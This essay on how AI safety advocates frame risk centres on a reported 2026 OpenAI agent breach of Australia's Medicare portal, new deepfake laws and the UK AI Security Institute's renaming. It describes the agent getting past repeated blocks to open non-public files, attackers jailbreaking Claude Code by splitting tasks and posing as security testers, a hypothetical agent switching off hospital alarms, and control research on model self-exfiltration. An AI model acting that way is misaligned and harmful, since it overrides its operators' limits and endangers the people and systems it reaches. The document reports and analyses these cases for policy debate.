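# How AI safety advocates frame risk, and what each frame costs

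## What is a frame, and which ones do AI safety advocates use?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who press governments, companies and the public to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some worry mainly about criminals who use AI for fraud or cyberattacks, some about AI systems that escape human control, and others about children, jobs or national security. To be heard, an advocate usually has to lead with one of these concerns, and researchers in communication and sociology call the way the advocate presents it a frame. The frame influences who joins a campaign and what laws come out of it. It can also affect which AI systems people consider acceptable years later.

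A break-in at an Australian government website illustrates the choice of frame. In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, ran an internal test in which an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of its own steps, such as searching the web) had to research medical spending. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the agent. The agent got round the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that the company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the government until 10 September. When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach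 public later that month, he and others described it in four different ways.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, treated the breach as a crime. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," he said in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Albanese likewise asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to call in the federal police. But a crime needs an offender, and nobody had told the agent to break in. The police later said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reporting. Ministers instead considered a new offence of failing to prevent such behaviour, which would make the company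 the offender.

In a security frame, the same event was a weakness in the state's defences. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, assisted the forensic investigation, and a journalist asked Albanese whether a foreign state was behind the agent. In this frame, the remedy is mostly better security. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the minister responsible had asked for the data to be moved from the ageing portal to a better-protected one.

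OpenAI itself suggested a loss of control when its spokesperson said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and Albanese told reporters that humans must remain in control. In this frame, the fault lies in how the company trained and tested the agent. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, proposed a matching remedy in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. She said testers should examine the path an agent takes to its goal, not only whether it reaches it.

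Albanese also described a corporate failure, saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had then written to a public mailbox. That complaint is an argument for a legal duty to report. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome such a duty and acknowledged that notification was so far voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

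In November the government accepted remedies that address all four descriptions of the problem, among them mandatory reporting, a regulator that evaluates models, tighter government networks and a review of the criminal law. A government with a taskforce can act on all four, but advocates with ten minutes in front of a minister usually have to choose which to present.

### What a frame does

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text to promote a particular reading of events. A speaker can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war treated civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them for atheistic aggression and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

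The Medicare breach can be broken down in the same way. If it is described as a crime, the problem is illegal entry, the cause is an offender, the judgement is guilt and the remedy is punishment. If it is described as a loss of control, the problem is an agent that exceeded its task, the cause is flawed training and the remedy is testing or restraint before release. The judgement is less settled in this case, since a speaker may call the company reckless or just call the science immature.

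Entman cites an experiment in which wording alone had a large effect. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme would "save 200", 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same programme as one under which 400 would die, 22 percent chose it. The facts in the two versions were the same, whereas someone who calls the Medicare breach a crime points to different facts from someone who calls it a loss of control. Entman also cites a survey result that is closer to AI politics. A majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Entman added that a person with firm prior views might resist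 either wording, and that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

### Belief, salience and action

*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews about fifteen years of research on how social movements frame their causes. It gives a central place to three tasks that the same two sociologists had set out in 1988. Diagnosis identifies a problem and someone to blame for it, prognosis proposes a remedy and a plan for obtaining it, and motivation gives people a reason to act themselves. Albanese's statement covered diagnosis and remedy thoroughly, but he had little need to motivate listeners because he could set up a taskforce on his own authority. A protest group commenting on the same breach would have to explain why a listener should write to a member of parliament and why the letter might help.

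Benford and Snow found some evidence that the diagnosis constrains which remedies seem reasonable. For example, once a speaker has blamed a hacker, a limit on how capable AI models may become sounds irrelevant. They also described how the motivational task can backfire. In the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the threat came to feel less able to do anything about it, and they kept going by appealing to duty.

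A frame can have three separate effects. It may change what people believe, for instance about whether AI needs regulation. It may raise an issue's salience, which in opinion research means how important people think it is compared with other issues. (Entman uses the word more narrowly, for the prominence of a detail within a message.) And it may lead people to act, by voting, giving money or attending events.

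Belief, salience and action can easily change independently of one another. In a British survey cited in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. Yet the director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, has said that its protests are often very small. By contrast, the public disliked it when the climate group Insulate Britain blocked major roads, but the research group Social Change Lab credits the protests with making home insulation a much more prominent issue. Message tests mostly ask for opinions straight after people read a text, so they are better evidence about belief than about salience or action.

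### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

A frame is a way of talking about danger, and is easy to confuse with a classification of how the danger comes about. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, and argued for adding a structural perspective.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person or group to cause harm. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a clear case. Intruders whom Anthropic believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and got into a few. They broke the attack into innocent-looking pieces and told the model that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work,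 while humans stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "accidents" to mean harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Within this category, AI safety researchers worry most about misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal its developers did not want, or pursues a goal by means they did not want. The Medicare breach is an example, which OpenAI found during a review of what it called "misaligned model activity".

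Structural risk arises from the environment in which people build and use AI, including competition and weak institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for it by asking whether the danger would remain much the same if one person behaved better. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when Uber's self-driving unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive. A structural account of the Medicare breach would explain why a company could run an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards, and why no law required the company to report what happened.

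Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both older categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of individuals. The criticism applies especially to misuse, where a visible culprit makes the earlier steps easy to forget.

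A speaker can still use any frame for any of these risks. Australia's proposed failure-to-prevent offence would apply criminal law to a misaligned agent. Conversely, Common Dreams reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, took Anthropic's espionage report as proof that AI regulation had to become a national priority immediately. The report itself recommended better detection and more sharing of threat information.

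### The main frames

Four frames recur in AI safety campaigns. Opponents respond with counter-frames, which are rival presentations of the same issue. The table includes a common one, the claim that companies stoke fear to win rules that suit them, a practice known as regulatory capture.

| Frame | Culprit | Victim | Remedy | Natural allies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-control | Fraudsters, hackers, makers of abuse images | The people they target | Offences, policing, access limits, safeguards in models | Police, interior ministries, child-protection groups, AI companies that can monitor users | Harm that nobody intended; competitive pressure on developers |
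| Security | Hostile states, terrorists, makers of weapons | The state and its infrastructure | Cyber defence, export controls, government testing | Defence and intelligence agencies, legislators worried about China | Harm from a state's own AI; the case for cooperation with rivals |
| Loss of control | AI systems with unintended goals, and their developers | Potentially everyone | Tests before release, limits on capability, a pause | AI researchers, protest groups such as PauseAI | Harms that people already suffer; misuse of AI that works as designed |
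| Everyday harms | AI companies and employers | Children, workers, artists, people living near data centres | Liability, labour rules, planning limits | Parents, unions, artists, local groups | Rare catastrophes; dangers inside laboratories |
| Counter-frame: regulatory capture | AI companies that spread alarm | Start-ups and developers of open models | Fewer or lighter rules | Technology investors, open-model developers | The harm that prompted the debate |

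Advocates can combine corporate failure, the fourth description of the Medicare breach, with any of the first four frames. Murphy combined it with everyday harms in 2025 when he accused the leading companies of racing to deploy "job-killing" AI (Perrigo, 2025, *TIME100 AI 2025*).

Advocates also combine frames. Sociologists hypothesise that the more problems a frame covers, the more groups it can reach, provided the problems plausibly connect. But Benford and Snow report that movements that expanded their frames to include new concerns often fell into disputes over purity and turf. Much of this research consists of case studies, many of them of movements that succeeded in mobilising people, so it is better at showing what can happen than how often it happens.

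### Speakers and audiences

For most of its history, AI safety advocacy took place inside institutions. Transformer describes advocates who took jobs at leading AI companies to work on safety research, joined governments or lobbied from think tanks. Their gains included American and European transparency rules, though President Trump's administration rescinded the American order. Non-profit research groups address a wider audience and often use several frames. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, stresses in its newsletter *AISN #71* how much easier AI makes it to carry out successful cyberattacks. Protest groups such as PauseAI address the public directly. AI companies also act as advocates when they publish cases of misuse and recommend a response, but they have products to defend. Anthropic used its espionage report to argue that the abilities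 the intruders exploited also make Claude crucial for cyber defence, which is an argument for continuing to release such models.

These speakers have four main audiences, with different needs. Officials look for something their agency has the power to do. Albanese's taskforce brought together cyber, AI and health-payment bodies under his own department but did not include the police, a membership that fits a security problem better than a crime. Legislators need a bill they can defend to constituents and donors. If Benford and Snow are right, voters respond most readily to claims that match their daily experience, which favours warnings about everyday harms over warnings about extinction. AI companies can change their systems without waiting for a law, and can also spend heavily to oppose one.

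The best-received frame does not always win. Benford and Snow cite a study of the American civil rights movement in which the "rights" frame prevailed largely because of who controlled funding and who had the favour of political elites. Money and political influence also matter in AI. Leading the Future, a network of political committees with backers from the AI industry, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development. A mass campaign also risks movement capture, in which allies take it over for aims that its founders do not share. The writer Anton Leicht has opposed building a popular AI safety movement partly for this reason.

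### Narrowing and agenda loss

Two costs of a frame matter most when judging whether it was a good choice. One is narrowing, which happens when the law and the public come to treat fewer AI systems, uses or users as acceptable. Anthropic's response to the espionage campaign shows how narrowing could begin. The company could ban the intruders' accounts and build better detectors because it controls access to Claude and can see how people use it. No developer can do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If officials come to think of safe AI as AI whose provider can watch and exclude its users, they will distrust open-weight models regardless of what most people do with them.

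Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, raised this objection within days. He accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare legislators into rules that would disadvantage open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). A month earlier, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had similarly accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Meta had released its own open-weight models, so LeCun had a stake in the matter. His objection still deserves an answer, because it holds even if everything in Anthropic's report is true.

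Some rules are meant to restrict which AI systems are available or who can use them. Few people object when the law bans tools built to make images of child abuse, and PauseAI wants to stop a whole class of powerful systems. Restriction is a drawback when it excludes systems or users that add little danger.

Agenda loss occurs when policymakers drop some risks because the chosen frame doesn't cover them. If Australia had written its rules with only the Claude case in mind, inspectors would have looked for malicious users, but the Medicare agent had none. Entman described how this kind of omission can sustain itself. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders debated whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Journalists covered that debate, which left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because the idea got little publicity, it won few supporters, so leaders felt no pressure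 to consider it.

Either drawback can occur without the other. A licensing scheme for all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would limit what developers may release, but it would not necessarily leave out any risk. A duty to report only attacks that criminals carry out with AI would restrict no system, but the regulator would never learn of an incident like the Medicare breach.

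## Why do some advocates present AI risk as misuse and crime?

Some advocates present AI risk as misuse and crime because they consider misuse the most urgent danger. Others worry more about AI systems escaping human control, but talk about crime first because listeners accept that concern more readily.

Some advocates present AI risk as misuse and crime partly because the culprit is familiar. A minister who knows nothing about how companies train AI models still knows what a blackmailer or a terrorist is. Fraud, blackmail and hacking are also crimes whether or not the offender uses AI, and police forces and interior ministries already deal with them. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it could add a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy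 Shift*. Australia, by contrast, had to plan a new offence and a new regulator to deal with the Medicare agent, which had no criminal behind it.

Politicians can also vote for measures against sex offenders and terrorists without agreeing on how far to trust technology companies or the state. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against fake sexual images by 409 votes to 2. A year later Minnesota's senate voted unanimously to ban AI tools that undress people in photographs, and only one member of the state's lower house withheld support, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. These votes show agreement about sexual images, but they don't show whether the same legislators would restrict a general-purpose model because a terrorist might misuse it.

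Researchers can test for many of the harms from misuse. In an experiment that OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 biology experts and students worked through the steps of creating a biological threat, half with the internet alone and half with GPT-4 as well. The GPT-4 group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. A result like this goes out of date with the next model, but researchers can repeat the experiment. It is harder to test whether a model would deceive its developers, because a capable model may recognise the test.

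Finally, the misuse frame does not require listeners to accept any claim about what a machine wants. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described this problem in an online debate that Krueger (2023) began with *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. When Byrnes warned that AI might kill everyone, people often assumed that somebody would have ordered it to, however often he explained that he meant a system acting against its makers' wishes. They found a human killer more believable than a disobedient machine, which sounded like science fiction to them. Advocates who talk about terrorists can build on the assumption that a person would be responsible instead of having to overcome it.

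### From a 2018 report to a presidential order

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and 24 others from universities, companies and campaign organisations, was an early and influential statement of this frame. They sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, and illustrated them with scenarios such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a finance ministry. They explicitly excluded the danger that well-meaning developers might neglect safety as they race each other. This was a decision about the report's scope, but it is also an early example of a focus on malice leaving structural risk for others to address.

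The report suggested that researchers consider sharing some work less openly, though it had no legal force. OpenAI, which had contributed authors, tried this a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage in fluent English, but published only a version with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, and in November OpenAI released the original, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given others time to prepare. OpenAI did not publish the parameters of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and customers had to use it through the company's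 service.

By October 2023 the frame had reached the White House. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to tell the government when they trained certain powerful models and to share safety test results. The order's definition of such models included those that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and those that could enable powerful cyberattacks. It also included models that could evade human control through deception, a danger that doesn't require a criminal. The order thus included loss of control in what officials could otherwise read as a list of security threats. In practice, the reporting duty at first applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of their capabilities.

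President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The weapons and cyber criteria have lasted longer in companies' policies. According to the blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all consider both kinds of catastrophe.

### Offences for AI-made sexual images

In criminal law, this frame has been most successful where the harm is sexual. "Nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, had been downloaded 483 million times by April 2026, according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Governments first punished people who publish such images, and have since moved towards punishing those who make them or supply the tools.

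In the United States, teenagers whose classmates had made fake nudes of them, including Elliston Berry of Texas, campaigned for a federal law. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it, and Melania Trump lobbied for it. The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Newsroom America reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this duty, immediately sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

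*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes the first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio. He had threatened women, sent AI-made sexual images of one of them, and posted AI-made abuse images of boys from his community. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse. Prosecutors had added the new offence to these older ones, which is how supporters of the frame expect it to work. But most of the sentence cannot be credited to the Act, because its offence of publishing such images carries at most three years.

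Critics of the Act fear it will lead platforms to remove too much. Thakker (2026), in *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry*, pointed out that after an earlier American law made platforms liable for promoting prostitution, several sites banned sex workers altogether, which pushed some into more dangerous work offline. The new Act doesn't require platforms to check who is requesting a removal, so a stranger could have lawful pictures taken down. Thakker also thought the Act did too little for victims. Platforms find copies of an image by its digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the image even slightly. Someone with an AI tool can produce thousands of altered versions, and the victim may have to report each one.

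British law applies earlier in the supply of fake intimate images. In 2025, after a campaign by the Conservative peer Charlotte Owen and women's groups, Parliament made it an offence to create or request such an image of an adult. Ministers had not yet brought the offence into force when, around the new year, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make thousands of images undressing women and children, as The Independent recounted in *What to know about UK legal changes*. The scandal hurried ministers into acting. On 15 January one of them signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which brought the offence into force on 6 February.

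The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April, contains two further offences aimed at tools. One concerns child sexual abuse images. Offenders were further training ordinary image models on abuse images, sometimes to reproduce a particular child. Making the images was already illegal, but owning the altered model was not. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, pressed for a change. The government's factsheet on the act relies on the charity's evidence, including a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. The IWF also found 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet's percentage increase implies that it found 13 the year before.

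Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool for creating AI-made abuse images faces up to five years in prison. The section was still not in force in late August. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets people who adapt models for abuse. A company therefore faces little risk of prosecution under it if abusers adapt the company's ordinary model. The IWF (2026) found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

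The Act's other tool offence covers nudification tools. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, was among those who had called for a ban. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, carries up to three years in prison for making or supplying such a tool. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the supplier was providing it for nudification. A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people making images without consent. This gives companies that offer image generators a reason to build safeguards, which a law against individual users does not. In October the Home Office (2026) issued police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*.

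The European Union and Minnesota have used the moral appeal of the crime-control frame to support rules that work more like product regulation. An EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, or images of child abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who led work on the ban, spoke of schoolgirls and colleagues and promised to stop the images "at source". Providers must have safeguards such as abuse detection, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. But *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) found in June that many national authorities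 still lacked the powers to enforce it.

The package of amendments that banned AI-generated sexual deepfakes also postponed the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and credit decisions. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027 and those built into products until August 2028, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans AI-generated sexual deepfakes as high-risk rules face delays* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay before lawmakers added the ban, so the ban did not cause it, but the package let legislators vote for a popular prohibition and a weaker timetable at once.

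State Senator Erin Maye Quade campaigned for Minnesota's ban alongside women whose acquaintance had made fake nudes of them. The ban, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic nude images from a photograph of an identifiable person, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech. A district judge let the ban stand, but on 2 October a federal appeals court put it on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Masnick (2026), who condemned both nudify apps and Grok, also called the ban ridiculously overbroad. In an unrelated case in August, another appeals panel held that the US constitution protects the private possession at home of AI-made abuse images that depict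 no real child, as Cole reported. American advocates who want to move from punishing publication to banning tools can therefore expect a constitutional fight even when almost every legislator agrees with them.

AI safety groups joined this cause but did not start it. In early 2024 ControlAI, a London campaign group, and Encode, a youth-led American organisation then called Encode Justice, took part in a campaign to ban deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. ControlAI wanted the law to hold the whole supply chain responsible, including model developers. *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, an open letter from the same period organised by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, likewise called for developers to be liable if people could too easily get round their safeguards. This demand mattered beyond deepfakes to anyone worried about more powerful systems,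 because it would establish that developers must answer for what others foreseeably do with their models.

The British defence of "all reasonable steps" and the EU's safeguard requirement come close to that principle for one kind of image. But victims, child-protection charities and women's groups did most of the campaigning, and in Britain the Grok scandal was the main thing that hurried ministers. The new laws are good evidence that legislators act quickly against a visible harm with sympathetic victims, but much weaker evidence that AI safety groups gain influence by presenting AI risk as a crime problem.

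### Two meanings of misuse

Misuse includes larger dangers than an offender with a nudify app. In *Two different meanings of "misuse"*, Shlegeris distinguishes two that advocates often conflate. One is that AI gives weak actors, such as terrorists, the ability to do enormous harm. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried seriously to produce biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, but might have succeeded with expert help from an AI system. This danger is greatest where AI helps attackers much more than defenders. The other is that people who are already powerful use AI to entrench themselves. A head of government might use it to seize unlawful powers and watch every opponent, or the chief executive of an AI company might use the company's most capable system to do the same.

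These two kinds of misuse need different remedies. A developer can train its model to refuse a terrorist's request, or remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Neither measure does much against a chief executive who can order engineers to train a version that refuses nothing. Protecting the model from theft doesn't help either, because the people misusing it would be authorised to use it. Shlegeris therefore favoured transparency, so that a small group could not gain such power unnoticed. He accused some advocates of justifying their work with the terrorist case, which is easy to defend, while implying that this work addressed all misuse.

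Refusals may still help a little against the powerful. If every ordinary copy of a model refuses to help with a coup, a conspirator has to obtain an unrestricted copy, and a company can require several people to approve that. But the crime-control frame is badly suited to this danger because it depends on the state to catch the offender. The new British tool offences include defences for members of the intelligence services acting in their work. That is sensible for people who investigate child abuse, but a similar exception in a law about surveillance or weapons would cover some of the people Shlegeris worries about most.

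### Where misuse meets misalignment

Another difficulty is that misuse may be hard to distinguish from misalignment. Ngo (2024), who researched the question at OpenAI, argued in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* for dropping the distinction. He reasoned that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to carry out a task on its own, and what happens next may look the same as if the system had gone wrong unprompted.

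Much of the technical work overlaps as well. A company that monitors its users for criminal requests needs many of the same tools as one that monitors its AI for disobedience. Looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to change a model's behaviour, is similar to looking for a model that behaves well until it detects a chance to defect. If Ngo is right, a law passed to stop criminals could also lead to safeguards against misalignment.

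For policy, Ngo thought it more important to ask who the actors are and how powerful they are. People usually discuss biological weapons as a terrorist threat and conclude that developers should not publish their models. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have capable AI whether or not developers publish their models. Someone who worries chiefly about states might therefore want more open models, to help everyone else with defence. Ngo proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. He hoped the term would unite people who fear small groups with those who fear governments and large companies.

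The proposal fits attempts to take over a country better than it fits ordinary crime. For example, a man who makes fake nudes of a neighbour is not seizing power. A court also cannot ignore who was in charge, because it has to decide whom to punish.

Krueger had criticized the related terms "accident" and "misuse". He argued that calling a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, although they should have known better. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the word often has the opposite effect, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought that "structural" risk, by contrast, sounded like nobody's fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when competition is pushing them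 to be less careful.

Calling a harm an "accident" can obscure the pressures on a company, while calling it "structural" can obscure the company's own role. Byrnes, who defended the distinction between harms that designers intend and those they don't, also gave an example that fits neither accident nor misuse. Two countries each order an AI system to win a war, the systems obey, and everyone dies in the crossfire, though nobody wanted that result.

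A single agent can cause similar trouble. Suppose an extortionist tells an AI agent to get £50,000 out of a hospital supplier by Friday. The agent buys a stolen password, enters the supplier's network and locks its records. When the supplier does not pay, the agent discovers that the same network carries the alarms for several hospital wards. It switches them off to increase the pressure, although the extortionist wanted money and never thought of the alarms.

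The extortionist's goal makes this case misuse, but the attack on the alarms looks like misalignment. Rob Bensinger, another participant in Krueger's debate, suggested counting a case as an accident if the person in charge completely fails to get what they wanted from the AI, since their intentions then make no difference to the outcome. Under that rule, this case would be an accident if the agent ignored the ransom and pursued something else, but the rule does not settle the case as described because the extortionist may well be paid.

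If a small firm asks the same agent to collect a genuine debt of £50,000 from the supplier by Friday, and the agent takes exactly the same steps, there is no extortionist to prosecute. A model trained to refuse criminal requests would not refuse this one, because collecting a debt is legal. Yet some controls would stop both attacks, such as a monitor that detects when an agent enters a network with a stolen password, or a limit that prevents it from using any password its user did not supply. The difference between misuse and misalignment therefore matters much more to prosecutors and to engineers who design refusals than to engineers who have to contain an agent already at work. An advocate who tells legislators only about the extortionist could still win protection against the firm's agent, but the resulting law would have to make companies check what their agents do as well as who is using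 them.

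## What changed when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

The work of Britain's AI Safety Institute since it was renamed offers a test of whether a new frame changes what an organisation does. The government founded the institute in November 2023 to test the most capable AI models, often before companies release them. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political and military leaders.

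### What ministers announced

Ministers set out the priorities in a UK government press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. They said the institute would study risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve a human offender, so the announcement combined the security frame with the crime-control frame. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on subjects including AI-made child abuse images. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

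The government also tied security to economic growth. It argued that a stronger institute would make the public more confident in AI and so speed up its use. It announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same release. Talking about criminals probably suited this policy, because ministers could promise protection without casting doubt on AI products.

Kyle said both that the institute's work "won't change" and that it would have a "renewed focus". Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had. That was not quite right, because at the launch in 2023 the government had said the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the possibility of humanity losing control of AI. By the end of 2025 the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, described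 a shift to a "clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name".

On the day of his statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He said his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. He ended with a danger the press release had not mentioned. Citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and said the government must not ignore them.

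### An aeroplane and its pilot

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, criticized the change on the day it was announced. The center pointed out that English speakers talk about "safety" when a machine might be faulty, as in aviation safety, and "security" when they fear an attack, as in airport security. It objected that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to ignoring the condition of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. It argued that an AI system running a power grid or a water supply could malfunction and do enormous damage without any attacker, and that AI systems had already shown that they could deceive people and resist being shut down.

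The center told American policymakers that they could copy the British name as long as their own institute kept studying both misuse and faults in the systems. It did not ask Britain to restore the old name. Its objection was therefore a prediction about the British institute's work.

### Work on loss of control

The prediction was wrong. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute was hiring for two teams, Alignment and Control, to deal with the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent systems. The Alignment team tries to prevent misalignment, while the Control team looks for ways to stop a misaligned system from doing harm.

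In May the AI Security Institute published a fuller plan, *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six areas of risk. Cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science (research that could help to make either medicines or weapons) mainly concern malicious users. Autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience also include unintended harm. For autonomous systems, for example, researchers had written 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a model's parameters while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it.

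The control researchers had built close imitations of the computer systems inside leading AI companies. They planned to use these imitations to test whether monitors would catch an AI agent leaking secrets or sabotaging safety research. The institute's alignment team worked on how to ensure that very capable systems are honest. The team wrote in a companion post, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, that no known technical safeguard would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.

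The agenda also suggests how such work could fit inside a security institute. The control researchers wanted to use the methods that security specialists use against human intruders on AI agents. An engineer can limit what an agent can reach and check what it does, much as a company would with an employee who might be a spy. The security frame can therefore cover a dangerous AI system even when no human enemy is behind it. The crime-control frame adapts less easily, as the Medicare breach showed.

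Grants funded research on both kinds of danger. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a £5 million programme, with up to £200,000 per project, for work on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The institute's Alignment Project grew much larger. By February 2026, according to the institute, it had chosen its first 60 projects and its total funding had reached £27 million. Some of that money came from partners, so the total only partly reflects ministers' priorities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* openly presented the project as research into unintended autonomous behaviour and potential loss of control.

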